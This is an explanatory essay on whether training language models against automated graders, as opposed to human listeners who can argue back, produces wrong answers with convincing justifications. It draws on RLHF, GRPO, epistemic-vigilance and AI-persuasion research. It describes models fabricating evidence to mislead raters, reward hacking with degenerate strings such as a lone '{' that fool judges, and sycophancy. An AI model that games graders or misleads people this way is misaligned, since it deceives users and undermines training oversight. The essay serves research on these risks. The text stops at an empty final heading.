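# Automated graders and human audiences as evaluators of justifications

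## Justifications, evaluators and the argument to be tested

A justification is a set of reasons that someone offers in support of an answer or an action, whether or not those reasons led to it. Its evaluator is the person or program that accepts, rejects or scores it. The evaluator is usually another person, who can question the reasons and argue back. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give reasons for their answers, but developers train many of them to satisfy an automated grader that returns only a score. According to one argument, this training teaches models to write justifications that convince people of things that are false.

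In *Circus*, a science-fiction story by Alan E. Nourse, an alien called Parks is stranded on Earth. He tells a writer that a doctor gave him a complete physical examination and noticed nothing odd. The reason is clear from their conversation. Parks had already searched his own body for differences from human beings, down to skin texture and bone structure, and found none. Suppose a model is asked why the doctor noticed nothing, and it answers that Parks wore an excellent disguise. To support this, it quotes a line in which Parks describes spending weeks fitting a false skin. The answer is wrong, and the model made up the line.

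The false skin is an illustration, but the question and the wrong answer are real. They come from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on questions about long stories. Their trained model also chose the disguise, and quoted the doctor calling Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being. (Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence, although the doctor's words are Nourse's own. The model had taken a real line that fits either answer and used it for the wrong one.)

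A friend who has read the story doesn't remember a disguise, so the false skin immediately sounds wrong to her. She can ask where the line comes from and, if the reply is vague, check the book. After catching one invented quotation, she will probably trust the next one less.

Wen and colleagues gave their hired raters the passage and three minutes to decide. Passages in that collection average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in that time. A rater can search for the quoted line or judge how coherent the argument is, but must record a verdict without being able to question anyone.

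The reward model, which did the scoring during training, received less information than either. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It would still score the line about the false skin, but the score could not depend on whether the line was in the story.

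### How scores train a model

The model in training is called the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to each question in a batch, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A grader gives each answer a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards slightly more probable and the rest slightly less probable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), each round used 32 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem, and a run lasted 300 rounds.

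Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the eight answers to one problem with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage sets how strongly the update favours an answer. If the grader accepts one of the eight answers (reward 1) and rejects the others (reward 0), the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. The formula does not include correctness, so if the grader accepts a wrong answer to a problem the policy rarely solves, the update favours that answer as strongly as it would a correct one.

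A flaw in the grader therefore has no effect until the policy writes something that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues calculate how often a worthless pattern is rewarded. If the policy produces the pattern with probability *p*, and the grader accepts it with probability *FPR*, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct), then the pattern receives *N* × *p* × *FPR* rewards on average in a round of *N* answers. For example, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time receives about 1.5 rewards per round of 256 answers.

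In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people take part earlier. They rate or compare a collection of outputs, and the developers fit a reward model to those ratings, then train the policy against it. People do not score the new outputs during training because that would cost too much. So three quantities can differ, and Wen and colleagues give each its own symbol: whether the output is correct, as experts without a time limit would judge it; whether people working under a time limit approve of it; and what reward it earns in training.

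### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is trained to predict human preferences. It gives each output a single number, which means little by itself but is used to rank one output above another. The general-purpose reward model in the story experiment was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, look at the outputs of two models and say which is better.

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returns YES or NO, which the training program converts into a reward of 1 or 0. Some judges write out their own reasoning before giving a verdict. When no reference answer exists, as with an essay or advice, the judge has to work from the response alone.

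A mechanical check is a short program that compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the policy's code on test inputs. Lyu and colleagues used such a check to track whether answers were correct while a language-model judge assigned the rewards. The check agreed with a blind manual audit on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format. Because a mechanical check does not use the justification, a policy cannot raise its score by being persuasive. The check can still be too lenient. For programming problems, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which a faulty program can do.

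### Five properties of evaluators

The friend, the rater and the reward model differ in at least five respects, which only partly match the difference between people and machines.

One is *access to the facts*, meaning access that does not depend on the speaker. The friend has read the book. The rater has the text but little time, and the reward model had no text. A judge with a reference answer has limited access, because it can compare conclusions but may have no source for checking a quotation.

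*Attention to the speaker's motives* is the habit of asking why somebody wants to be believed and discounting what they say accordingly. A buyer does this with a car dealer. The raters in the story experiment could do little of it because the researchers did not tell them which of two models had written an output. Knowing this might have biased the comparison.

An evaluator can *answer back* if it can put a question or an objection to the speaker and wait for the reply before deciding. A low score also gives the policy some information, but only after the verdict, and it does not identify the step in the reasoning that failed.

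A person who discovers a deception usually judges the next claim of the same sort more strictly. This person has *a standard that changes after the evaluator has been fooled*. A fixed grader, one whose standard stays the same while the policy trains against it, will accept a trick in round 300 that it accepted in round 1. Developers can stop, retrain the grader and start again, so evaluators can have this property to different degrees.

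The last is *a personal penalty for accepting a falsehood*. The friend may repeat the story about the false skin and look foolish. The hired raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, but there is no such penalty for a reward model.

### The argument

With these terms the argument takes three premises.

1. Listeners who check and contest what they hear make bad justifications costly to offer.
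2. The graders that developers use in training lack the powers of such listeners.
3. Training strengthens whatever the evaluator accepts.

Therefore training produces convincing errors, that is, wrong answers whose justifications also persuade a competent person.

Premise 1 is a psychological claim. It draws on research into epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms people use to guard against being misinformed, and on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, which holds that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments and evaluate those of others. Premise 2 is a claim about current engineering practice and, given the five properties, is probably truer of some graders than of others.

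Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because a grader's mistakes can be harmless if they leave the order of the outputs intact. If a grader adds the same undeserved bonus to all eight answers in a group, the GRPO formula subtracts it again with the mean. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), graders whose errors preserved the ranking, including a language-model judge, did not damage the policy, whereas an over-lenient grader reduced its true reward in every replication. To do harm, an error must also be one that the policy's outputs sometimes trigger and that reliably earns them reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty graders, includes a case in which the policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. A more careful version of premise 3 is that training strengthens outputs that the policy already sometimes writes and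 that the evaluator ranks above the alternatives.

Even with that repair, the conclusion does not quite follow. Graders also accept correct answers, so a policy that can easily answer correctly will earn its rewards that way. The argument must therefore also assume that, on the questions at issue, a wrong answer that passes is easier to find than a correct one. Lyu and colleagues provide some support for this. They planted worthless patterns in a policy before training and found that training amplified them on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on easy ones. The argument also makes the much larger assumption that people share the grader's weaknesses.

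The claim that human audiences would have prevented the convincing errors is separate from the conclusion that training against automated graders produces them. It is also stronger, because it compares two ways of training. Even conclusive evidence that automated graders lead to convincing errors would not show whether people in the grader's place would have done better. To find out, researchers would have to train a policy against listeners who check and contest its justifications, and count the errors that survive. Premise 1 matters mainly for this comparative claim. The conclusion about automated graders could be true even if vigilant listeners achieved nothing, since a policy would still learn whatever its grader let through.

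There is reason to doubt that the comparative claim holds in general. Chandna and colleagues, though severe critics of the story experiment, grant that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and add that this has happened in production systems whose developers optimized for user feedback. Those human users mostly could not check or contest the answers, so the claim may hold for audiences that have the five properties but not for people who merely click on the answer they like.

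### Degenerate outputs and convincing errors

Much of the evidence that policies exploit their graders concerns degenerate outputs, which a flawed grader accepts but a person would reject at a glance. Lyu and colleagues tested a language-model judge that graded a policy's ordinary answers with an accuracy of 0.979. It accepted a lone "{" as the correct solution to 63% of mathematics problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" to 61%. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, similar strings also work on much larger models, including GPT-4o. In one of the studies tabulated in *Checking the Checkers*, 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty.

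The invented line about the false skin is fluent and relevant, and it would settle the question if it were real, so a reader who does not look it up has no reason to object.

Both count as reward hacking, which means gaining reward through flaws in the grader without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a measurable version, in which acceptance by the grader rises while correctness falls. But these two trends look the same whether the policy has learned to print brackets or to forge quotations. They show that the grader is approving a growing number of wrong outputs, but not how a person would judge those outputs.

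The two also differ in how much harm they do and how easily they arise. Wen and colleagues point out that people who recognize a bad output can refuse it, which limits the damage. They add that a policy has direct access to the training reward but not to the judgement of the people who will later read its answers. To mislead those people, it has to learn something that works beyond the grader, which is what transfer means. They have reason to expect transfer, because a reward model learns from human ratings. If raters fall for confident rhetoric, the reward model may come to score rhetoric highly, and a policy that learns rhetoric from it will persuade people too. The bracket shows that the policy can instead exploit a quirk that only the grader has.

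The training record cannot show which of these possibilities is true, so the claim about convincing errors depends on evidence of transfer to people. The test is to show people outputs from before and after training, without saying which is which, and see whether they approve a larger share of the wrong outputs from after training. Wen and colleagues computed that share only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that a change in the number of errors would not be mistaken for a change in their persuasiveness.

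Fooling a second automated grader is weaker evidence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a fairly small policy, Llama-3.1-8B, learned patterns that fooled stronger judges such as GPT-4.1. This shows transfer between language models, which may well share weaknesses that human readers do not have.

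## How human listeners check and contest what they are told

According to premise 1, offering a bad justification hurts the speaker because listeners check and contest it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) explain the psychology behind this premise, starting with a conflict of interest between speaker and hearer. A hearer normally wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer, such as a belief or a purchase, and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false.

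In this account, honest error is a smaller danger than deception. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so if error were the only danger, we might do well to believe everything we are told. But speakers' interests rarely match their listeners' exactly, and sometimes a speaker gains most by deceiving.

People still rely on what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers calibrate their trust well enough to gain from communication on average, and that vigilance therefore evolved together with the ability to communicate. The inference is indirect, because we can't tell how many lies hearers catch from the fact that communication survives. Speakers also have reasons to be honest besides the risk of being caught. Parents gain nothing by misleading the children they teach, and a true story is generally easier to manage than a false one.

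### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

A listener can ask whom to believe or what to believe. Whom to believe depends on the speaker's competence and benevolence, because a reliable speaker has genuine information and intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

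Assessing a speaker afresh on every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a quick general impression. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, judgements of trustworthiness made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. Such quick impressions can be wrong, but children make better-founded distinctions from an early age. At three they prefer informants who have been accurate before, and at four they can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

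Listeners check the content of a claim by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. That is too young to be a doctor, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. You can notice the conflict even if you didn't already suspect Lucy.

No hearer can compare each new sentence with everything she knows. Sperber and colleagues propose that she uses the beliefs that come to mind anyway while she works out what the speaker means. This check takes little effort but is incomplete. The friend who has read *Circus* can catch the invented line about the false skin, but someone who hasn't read the story knows nothing that conflicts with it.

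Vigilance of this kind is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People pass within inches of strangers without worrying because everybody watches, mostly unconsciously, where others are going, and they watch more closely when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. The opposite of vigilance is blind trust, like walking through the crowd with eyes shut. On this view, people can trust each other so widely because they all pay some attention.

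Attention has a cost, so hearers spend very little of it on claims that make no difference to them. If you hear a radio report about a sport that you neither know nor care about, you are unlikely to consider whether it is true. If somebody made you guess, you would probably guess that it was, since the reporter asserted it. This is a sensible economy, but it means that a person's skill at checking claims is a poor guide to how well she will check one that she has no use for. (The point applies to anyone whom researchers pay to judge answers to other people's questions.)

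### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

Vigilance also makes it harder for speakers who are right to convince their listeners. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Barbara believes that her and Andy's friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but Andy has just said that he doubts it and would not take her word for it. So she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, or may believe her about them, and once he thinks of them the girlfriend becomes more plausible. He can see for himself how the visits bear on the conclusion, without having to trust Barbara's judgement about Steve.

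According to Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved for exchanges like this one. In *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) write that people look mainly for reasons that support their own side (the myside bias) and check those reasons only superficially. Yet people are good at telling strong reasons from weak ones when somebody else offers them. The theory is meant to explain this pattern, which would be odd if reasoning existed to correct a solitary thinker's mistakes.

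Scientific training does not seem to remove the bias. Mercier and Heintz describe a 1977 experiment in which physical scientists and psychologists tried to find a simple rule behind the number series 2–4–6. Many held on to hypotheses that the evidence had already refuted, and fewer than 40% found the rule.

It makes sense for someone trying to persuade to look only for reasons on their own side, but it is harder to see why those reasons should be weak, since a weak argument is less likely to work. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answer that a speaker can usually leave it to the listener to find the weakness. The speaker doesn't know in advance which of many possible objections a particular listener has, and preparing for all of them would take a lot of thought, most of it wasted. It takes less effort to offer the first argument that comes to mind and add support only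 where the listener objects.

Suppose Andy replies that Steve's mother lives in New York. After this one reply, Barbara knows she has to explain why these visits are not family visits, and she can ignore every other doubt Andy might have had. On her own, she could only have guessed which doubt to address.

A speaker can save effort by starting with a careless argument and repairing it later, but only if the listener objects. If the listener stays silent or can only say yes or no, nobody repairs the argument. Mercier and Sperber point out that children learn from failure which arguments to drop, as when a child discovers that "because I want it" is no reason for taking a sibling's toy. But a speaker with a false conclusion also learns from objections how to defend it better. Contesting a bad justification penalizes the speaker only if she cannot find an equally bad replacement that the listener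 accepts.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Comparing how people produce arguments with how they evaluate them is difficult because the arguments usually differ too. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by having people evaluate arguments they had written themselves a few minutes earlier.

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 237 people in the United States online to answer five logic problems, each a syllogism with one premise left unstated. Participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw all the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and they could change their minds. The researchers had written this argument themselves for most of the problems.

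On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. The researchers told participants who had answered correctly that they had chosen the most common wrong answer, and told those who had answered wrongly that they had chosen the correct one. They presented each participant's real answer and argument as a stranger's.

At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it, and 53% said they had. The other 108 people had apparently mistaken their own argument for somebody else's. Of these, 60 (56%) rejected it and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them.

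This figure alone does not show good judgement, because someone who stubbornly stuck to what she believed was her own answer would also have rejected the argument, however good it was. The better evidence is that participants rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of the arguments for correct ones. As a result, the share of correct answers in this group rose from 41% to 62%.

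Trouche and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 174 people, to test whether people simply do better when they see a problem for the second time. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problems again, wrote a justification for each answer and had the chance to change it. After that, the researchers played the same trick as before.

Writing a justification did not help people tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Among those who later failed to notice that their own argument was presented as a stranger's, 67 kept their intuitive answer to the problem in question and 19 changed it, and they abandoned correct answers about as often as wrong ones (24% and 20%). They were more discriminating when they believed the same arguments came from someone else, rejecting 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for correct answers (58%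 overall).

In this experiment 46% said they had noticed the trick. Trouche and colleagues had to exclude them from the main analysis, because someone who recognizes her own argument is not evaluating a stranger's. But people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice. In the first experiment, 64% of them did, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The exclusions therefore left too many people with wrong answers in the sample, and they were the ones who most often rejected their own arguments.

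The published 56% and 58% are thus probably a little high for participants as a whole. If those who noticed would otherwise have rejected good and bad arguments at the same rates as those who didn't, a rough correction lowers the figures to about 53% and 54%, which makes little difference to the finding. But that assumption may be wrong, because people who noticed may have read more carefully or cared more about their arguments, and nobody knows how they would have judged them if the trick had worked. The results are good evidence about people who don't recognize their own reasoning after a few minutes, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

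The participants also made many mistakes. When they were shown their own argument for a wrong answer, 34% accepted it in the first experiment and 31% in the second. In the terms used for automated graders, their false positive rate was about a third, on problems with a provably correct answer.

They also had an advantage that many listeners lack, because each believed they had already given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues note that people evaluate an argument thoroughly mainly when they disagree with its conclusion, and are lenient towards others' arguments for conclusions they share. Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer has no answer of her own that would lead her to disagree.

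### Why groups solve logic problems, and when they don't

If people produce poor arguments but recognize good ones, they should reason better together than alone. Psychologists have often tested this with the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

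*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* collects results from three studies of this task. Working alone, 9% of participants solved it in two of the studies and 20% in the other. In groups, the figures were 70%, 50% and 63%. Most such studies used participants from rich Western countries, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that even specialists do not expect groups to do so well.

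In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether groups improve because their most confident member imposes an answer that is sometimes right. They gave individuals arguments against the answers they had chosen, and many switched to the correct answer without a confident group member to follow. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct but counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when members could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

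The second result bears closely on premise 1, because someone had to explain the correct answer in a way the others could follow, and just seeing it was not enough. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber say that members of such groups still produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way, and credit the groups' success to how members evaluate one another's reasons.

Group discussion helps only under certain conditions, most importantly that someone can demonstrate the answer. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* links a lone correct member's success to concepts the whole group shares and can use to prove an answer right or wrong. In the card task, anyone who understands the rule can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break it, but people arguing about the effects of a tax have no comparable proof.

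Group members also need to disagree, and to want the right answer more than they want to win. Mercier argues that the more people's opinions conflict, the more of the discussion they spend evaluating arguments rather than producing them. When everybody agrees from the start, people add reasons for the shared view without examining them closely, and the group may become more extreme. Mercier and Sperber give an example of a like-minded group that avoided this, the twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. They all thought slavery was wrong but disagreed about how to end it, and argument helped them settle on a goal they could achieve.

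A correct argument can also fail because it doesn't address the listener's mistake. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi used the horse-trading problem to raise this objection to Mercier and Sperber. In the usual version, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has made $20, but many people subtract the extra $10 he paid to buy it back. Participants who had made this mistake changed their minds only when the explanation dealt with the source of the error, not when the experimenters simply showed them the correct calculation.

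Mercier and Sperber reply that the participants were not in a group discussion, and that the participants' own calculation already contained the correct one with a mistaken step added, so they learned nothing new from seeing the two $10 profits again. The reply is reasonable, and it also suggests why answering back helps a listener. A participant who could say "but he lost $10 when he bought it back" would have told the other person exactly what to explain.

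### Doubts about human vigilance

Several psychologists and philosophers think this picture of the listener is too generous. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that people automatically believe what they are told and only afterwards reject it, if they do so at all. In a typical experiment, as Sperber and colleagues describe it, participants had to learn Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each of which came with a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them while the signal appeared. Gilbert predicted that people who missed the word FALSE would later remember the sentence as true, because they had believed it when they read it and had not gone on to reject it. The results confirmed this prediction.

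Sperber and colleagues object that the sentences gave nobody a reason to be vigilant, since nothing of interest follows if it is false that a Monishna is a star. In a similar experiment, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. This is a good reply to the claim that belief is always automatic. But the objection also implies that people may treat a falsehood as true, even after being warned, when they don't care about the statement and are thinking of something else.

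The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends a broader view, which he calls truth-default theory. He argues that people presume others are honest and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive for lying or a conflict with known facts. This presumption serves them well because most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves them exposed to the occasional liar. Sperber and colleagues question any theory of default trust on the grounds that people could hardly recognize the circumstances that call for suspicion unless they were already looking for them.

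Levine's prompts resemble the checks on speaker and content that Sperber and colleagues describe, so the dispute is partly about whether listeners ever stop checking. This hardly affects premise 1, because on either theory a justification that arouses no suspicion brings no penalty for the person who offers it, and a well-made false one may arouse none.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has argued that vigilance does little to detect deceit, and that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Research on lie detection supports his first point. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have training or the speaker is a three-year-old.

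Hearers can discourage lies that they fail to detect at the time. Sperber and colleagues suggest that speakers are honest partly because their audiences are vigilant, which leaves fewer situations in which a speaker gains by lying. A lie may be discovered later, when the facts emerge, and people who deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect. Experiments on whether participants can read a stranger's face don't measure either effect. But if honesty depends largely on deterrence, premise 1 applies only to speakers who expect to bear the consequences of being caught, and a listener's cleverness may be no protection against a speaker who doesn't.

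### Conversations with persuasive AI systems

Someone who talks with an unfamiliar AI system can answer back but often lacks the other advantages of a human audience. She may know little about the topic, and the system has no reputation with her to lose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such conversations, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues in writing with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position before and after.

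These conversations changed more minds than a text that nobody could question, which suggests that the chance to reply does not generally make people harder to persuade. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This does not prove that replying made people more vulnerable, because a conversation also gives the model room for many more claims. It is also not a mistake to be persuaded by good evidence, and an automated fact-checker rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate.

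The researchers then tried to make open-source Llama models more persuasive. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no significant effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Selecting replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

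The reward model had learned from real conversations in which participants were free to object to anything. Choosing the replies most likely to persuade such people still made the claims slightly less accurate. This gives an idea of what happens when human listeners set the standard, but it was not reinforcement learning of the kind that uses GRPO, because selecting among finished replies leaves the language model's parameters unchanged.

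The participants don't seem to have favoured falsehoods as such. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 of these claims per conversation when its instructions emphasized facts and evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The most likely explanation, which Hackenburg and colleagues also favour, is that inaccuracy was a by-product of producing so much information. Listeners who are more persuaded by a larger number of claims, and cannot check them, will therefore get more errors even if they don't want them.

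Human persuaders might have produced the same result, and a later study compared them with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 written conversations in which 6,923 people talked with an AI system or a human without being told which. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

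The AI systems were more persuasive than all of them. They beat the ordinary persuaders by 8.2 percentage points on a scale of agreement, and the debaters by 4.6. The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and professional canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

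People can be persuaded and still be vigilant if they are sorting the good claims from the bad. To examine this, the researchers compared fact-checks of the conversations with participants' answers about whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with a change of opinion.

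Speed and volume explain much of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

This may mean that long, rapid messages give people less chance to think of objections, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a reason to doubt that explanation. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if it were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4, so the AI had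 kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had.

Knowing more about the issue protected participants only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Being able to reply did not protect these listeners in the way that premise 1 requires. They could challenge any claim, yet they left the conversation with almost no idea how much of what they had read was false. Replying could still have helped a little, since neither study compared how many false claims people accept with and without the chance to reply while keeping the amount of information the same. But the contrast with the card task is large, most likely because someone who doubts that the 7 matters can ask why and check the explanation in her head, while someone who questions a figure about immigration gets more figures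 that she has no way of checking.

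## Human raters and users who score answers without replying

People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could object to what they read, but most of the people whose judgements shape language models only record a score. Some are paid raters who compare two answers for a developer, and others are users who press a thumbs-up button under a reply they like. They differ from a listener in a dispute on most of the five properties of evaluators, even though both are human.

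| Property | Listener in a dispute | Paid rater | User who clicks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Her own knowledge of the matter | Any sources the developer supplies, if she has time to read them | Knows her own situation, but often asked because she didn't know the answer |
| Attention to the speaker's motives | Strong, because the speaker plainly wants to win | Weak, because she usually doesn't know which model wrote the answer | Probably weak when the model agrees with her |
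| Answering back | Yes, before she decides | No | Yes, but the click doesn't record her objections |
| A standard that changes after a deception | Yes | Only if somebody tells her about it | Yes, but her earlier clicks stay in the data |
| A personal penalty for accepting a falsehood | She may act on it or repeat it | Little or none | Yes, but usually after the click |

In principle, a user can judge an answer better than a rater can, because she knows what she wanted, can question the model, and has to live with the result. But the developer collects only the rating she clicks, and she usually clicks it before she has acted on the answer.

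### How paid raters decide

Raters work fast. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items in each of two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Excluding long pauses, they took a median of 47 seconds per item for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness, which is enough time to read a short answer but hardly enough to look anything up. Explaining their judgements aloud afterwards took them about five times as long.

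Giving evaluators more time doesn't always lead to more checking. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of AI-written legal work, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. They could skim documents of more than 100 pages, and they had to choose a winner even if the choice felt like a coin toss. These instructions show how little checking the job allows, but they don't measure how many errors evaluators miss, which Wen and colleagues tried to count in their study with a three-minute limit.

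Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons, whereas choosing at random would produce a match about half the time. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

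Random inconsistency would do limited damage, because errors in both directions largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A policy can exploit only systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many errors are systematic. People often have no opinion until asked, and then construct one from whatever cues are available. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The averages should have moved much less if the inconsistency had been random.

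Length is the best-known cue. Some of the evidence comes from volunteers on comparison websites, who are halfway between raters and users because they judge answers to their own questions without knowing which models wrote them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the odds that one answer beats another from the differences between them. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is longer by one unit on the researchers' scale wins about 58% of the time. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was 0.156, which gives a win rate of about 54%.

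A longer answer may be a better one, but the same voters' treatment of citations is harder to excuse. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited web page supported the claim it accompanied. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. These voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they justified the claims. The analysis is correlational, so voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons.

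Experts behave differently. On a similar website for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found a length coefficient of only 0.141 and a clear preference for citations that supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons made on that site by 102 researchers. With length and content held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral-level training penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

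Like the volunteers, the experts could not argue with the model. They may have been harder to impress because they knew the field or because they had access to the cited sources. A mismatched reference list is also easy to spot without opening the sources. The websites attracted different questions, so the comparison can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that people who score answers without replying aren't necessarily gullible.

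Evaluators also tend to favor agreeable answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers and a slight one for warmer, more supportive answers. This second preference may be stronger when the answer supports the evaluator personally. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic answers, which agreed with them or flattered them excessively, as higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those in the live conversations could have objected to the flattery, but they had little reason to.

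### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

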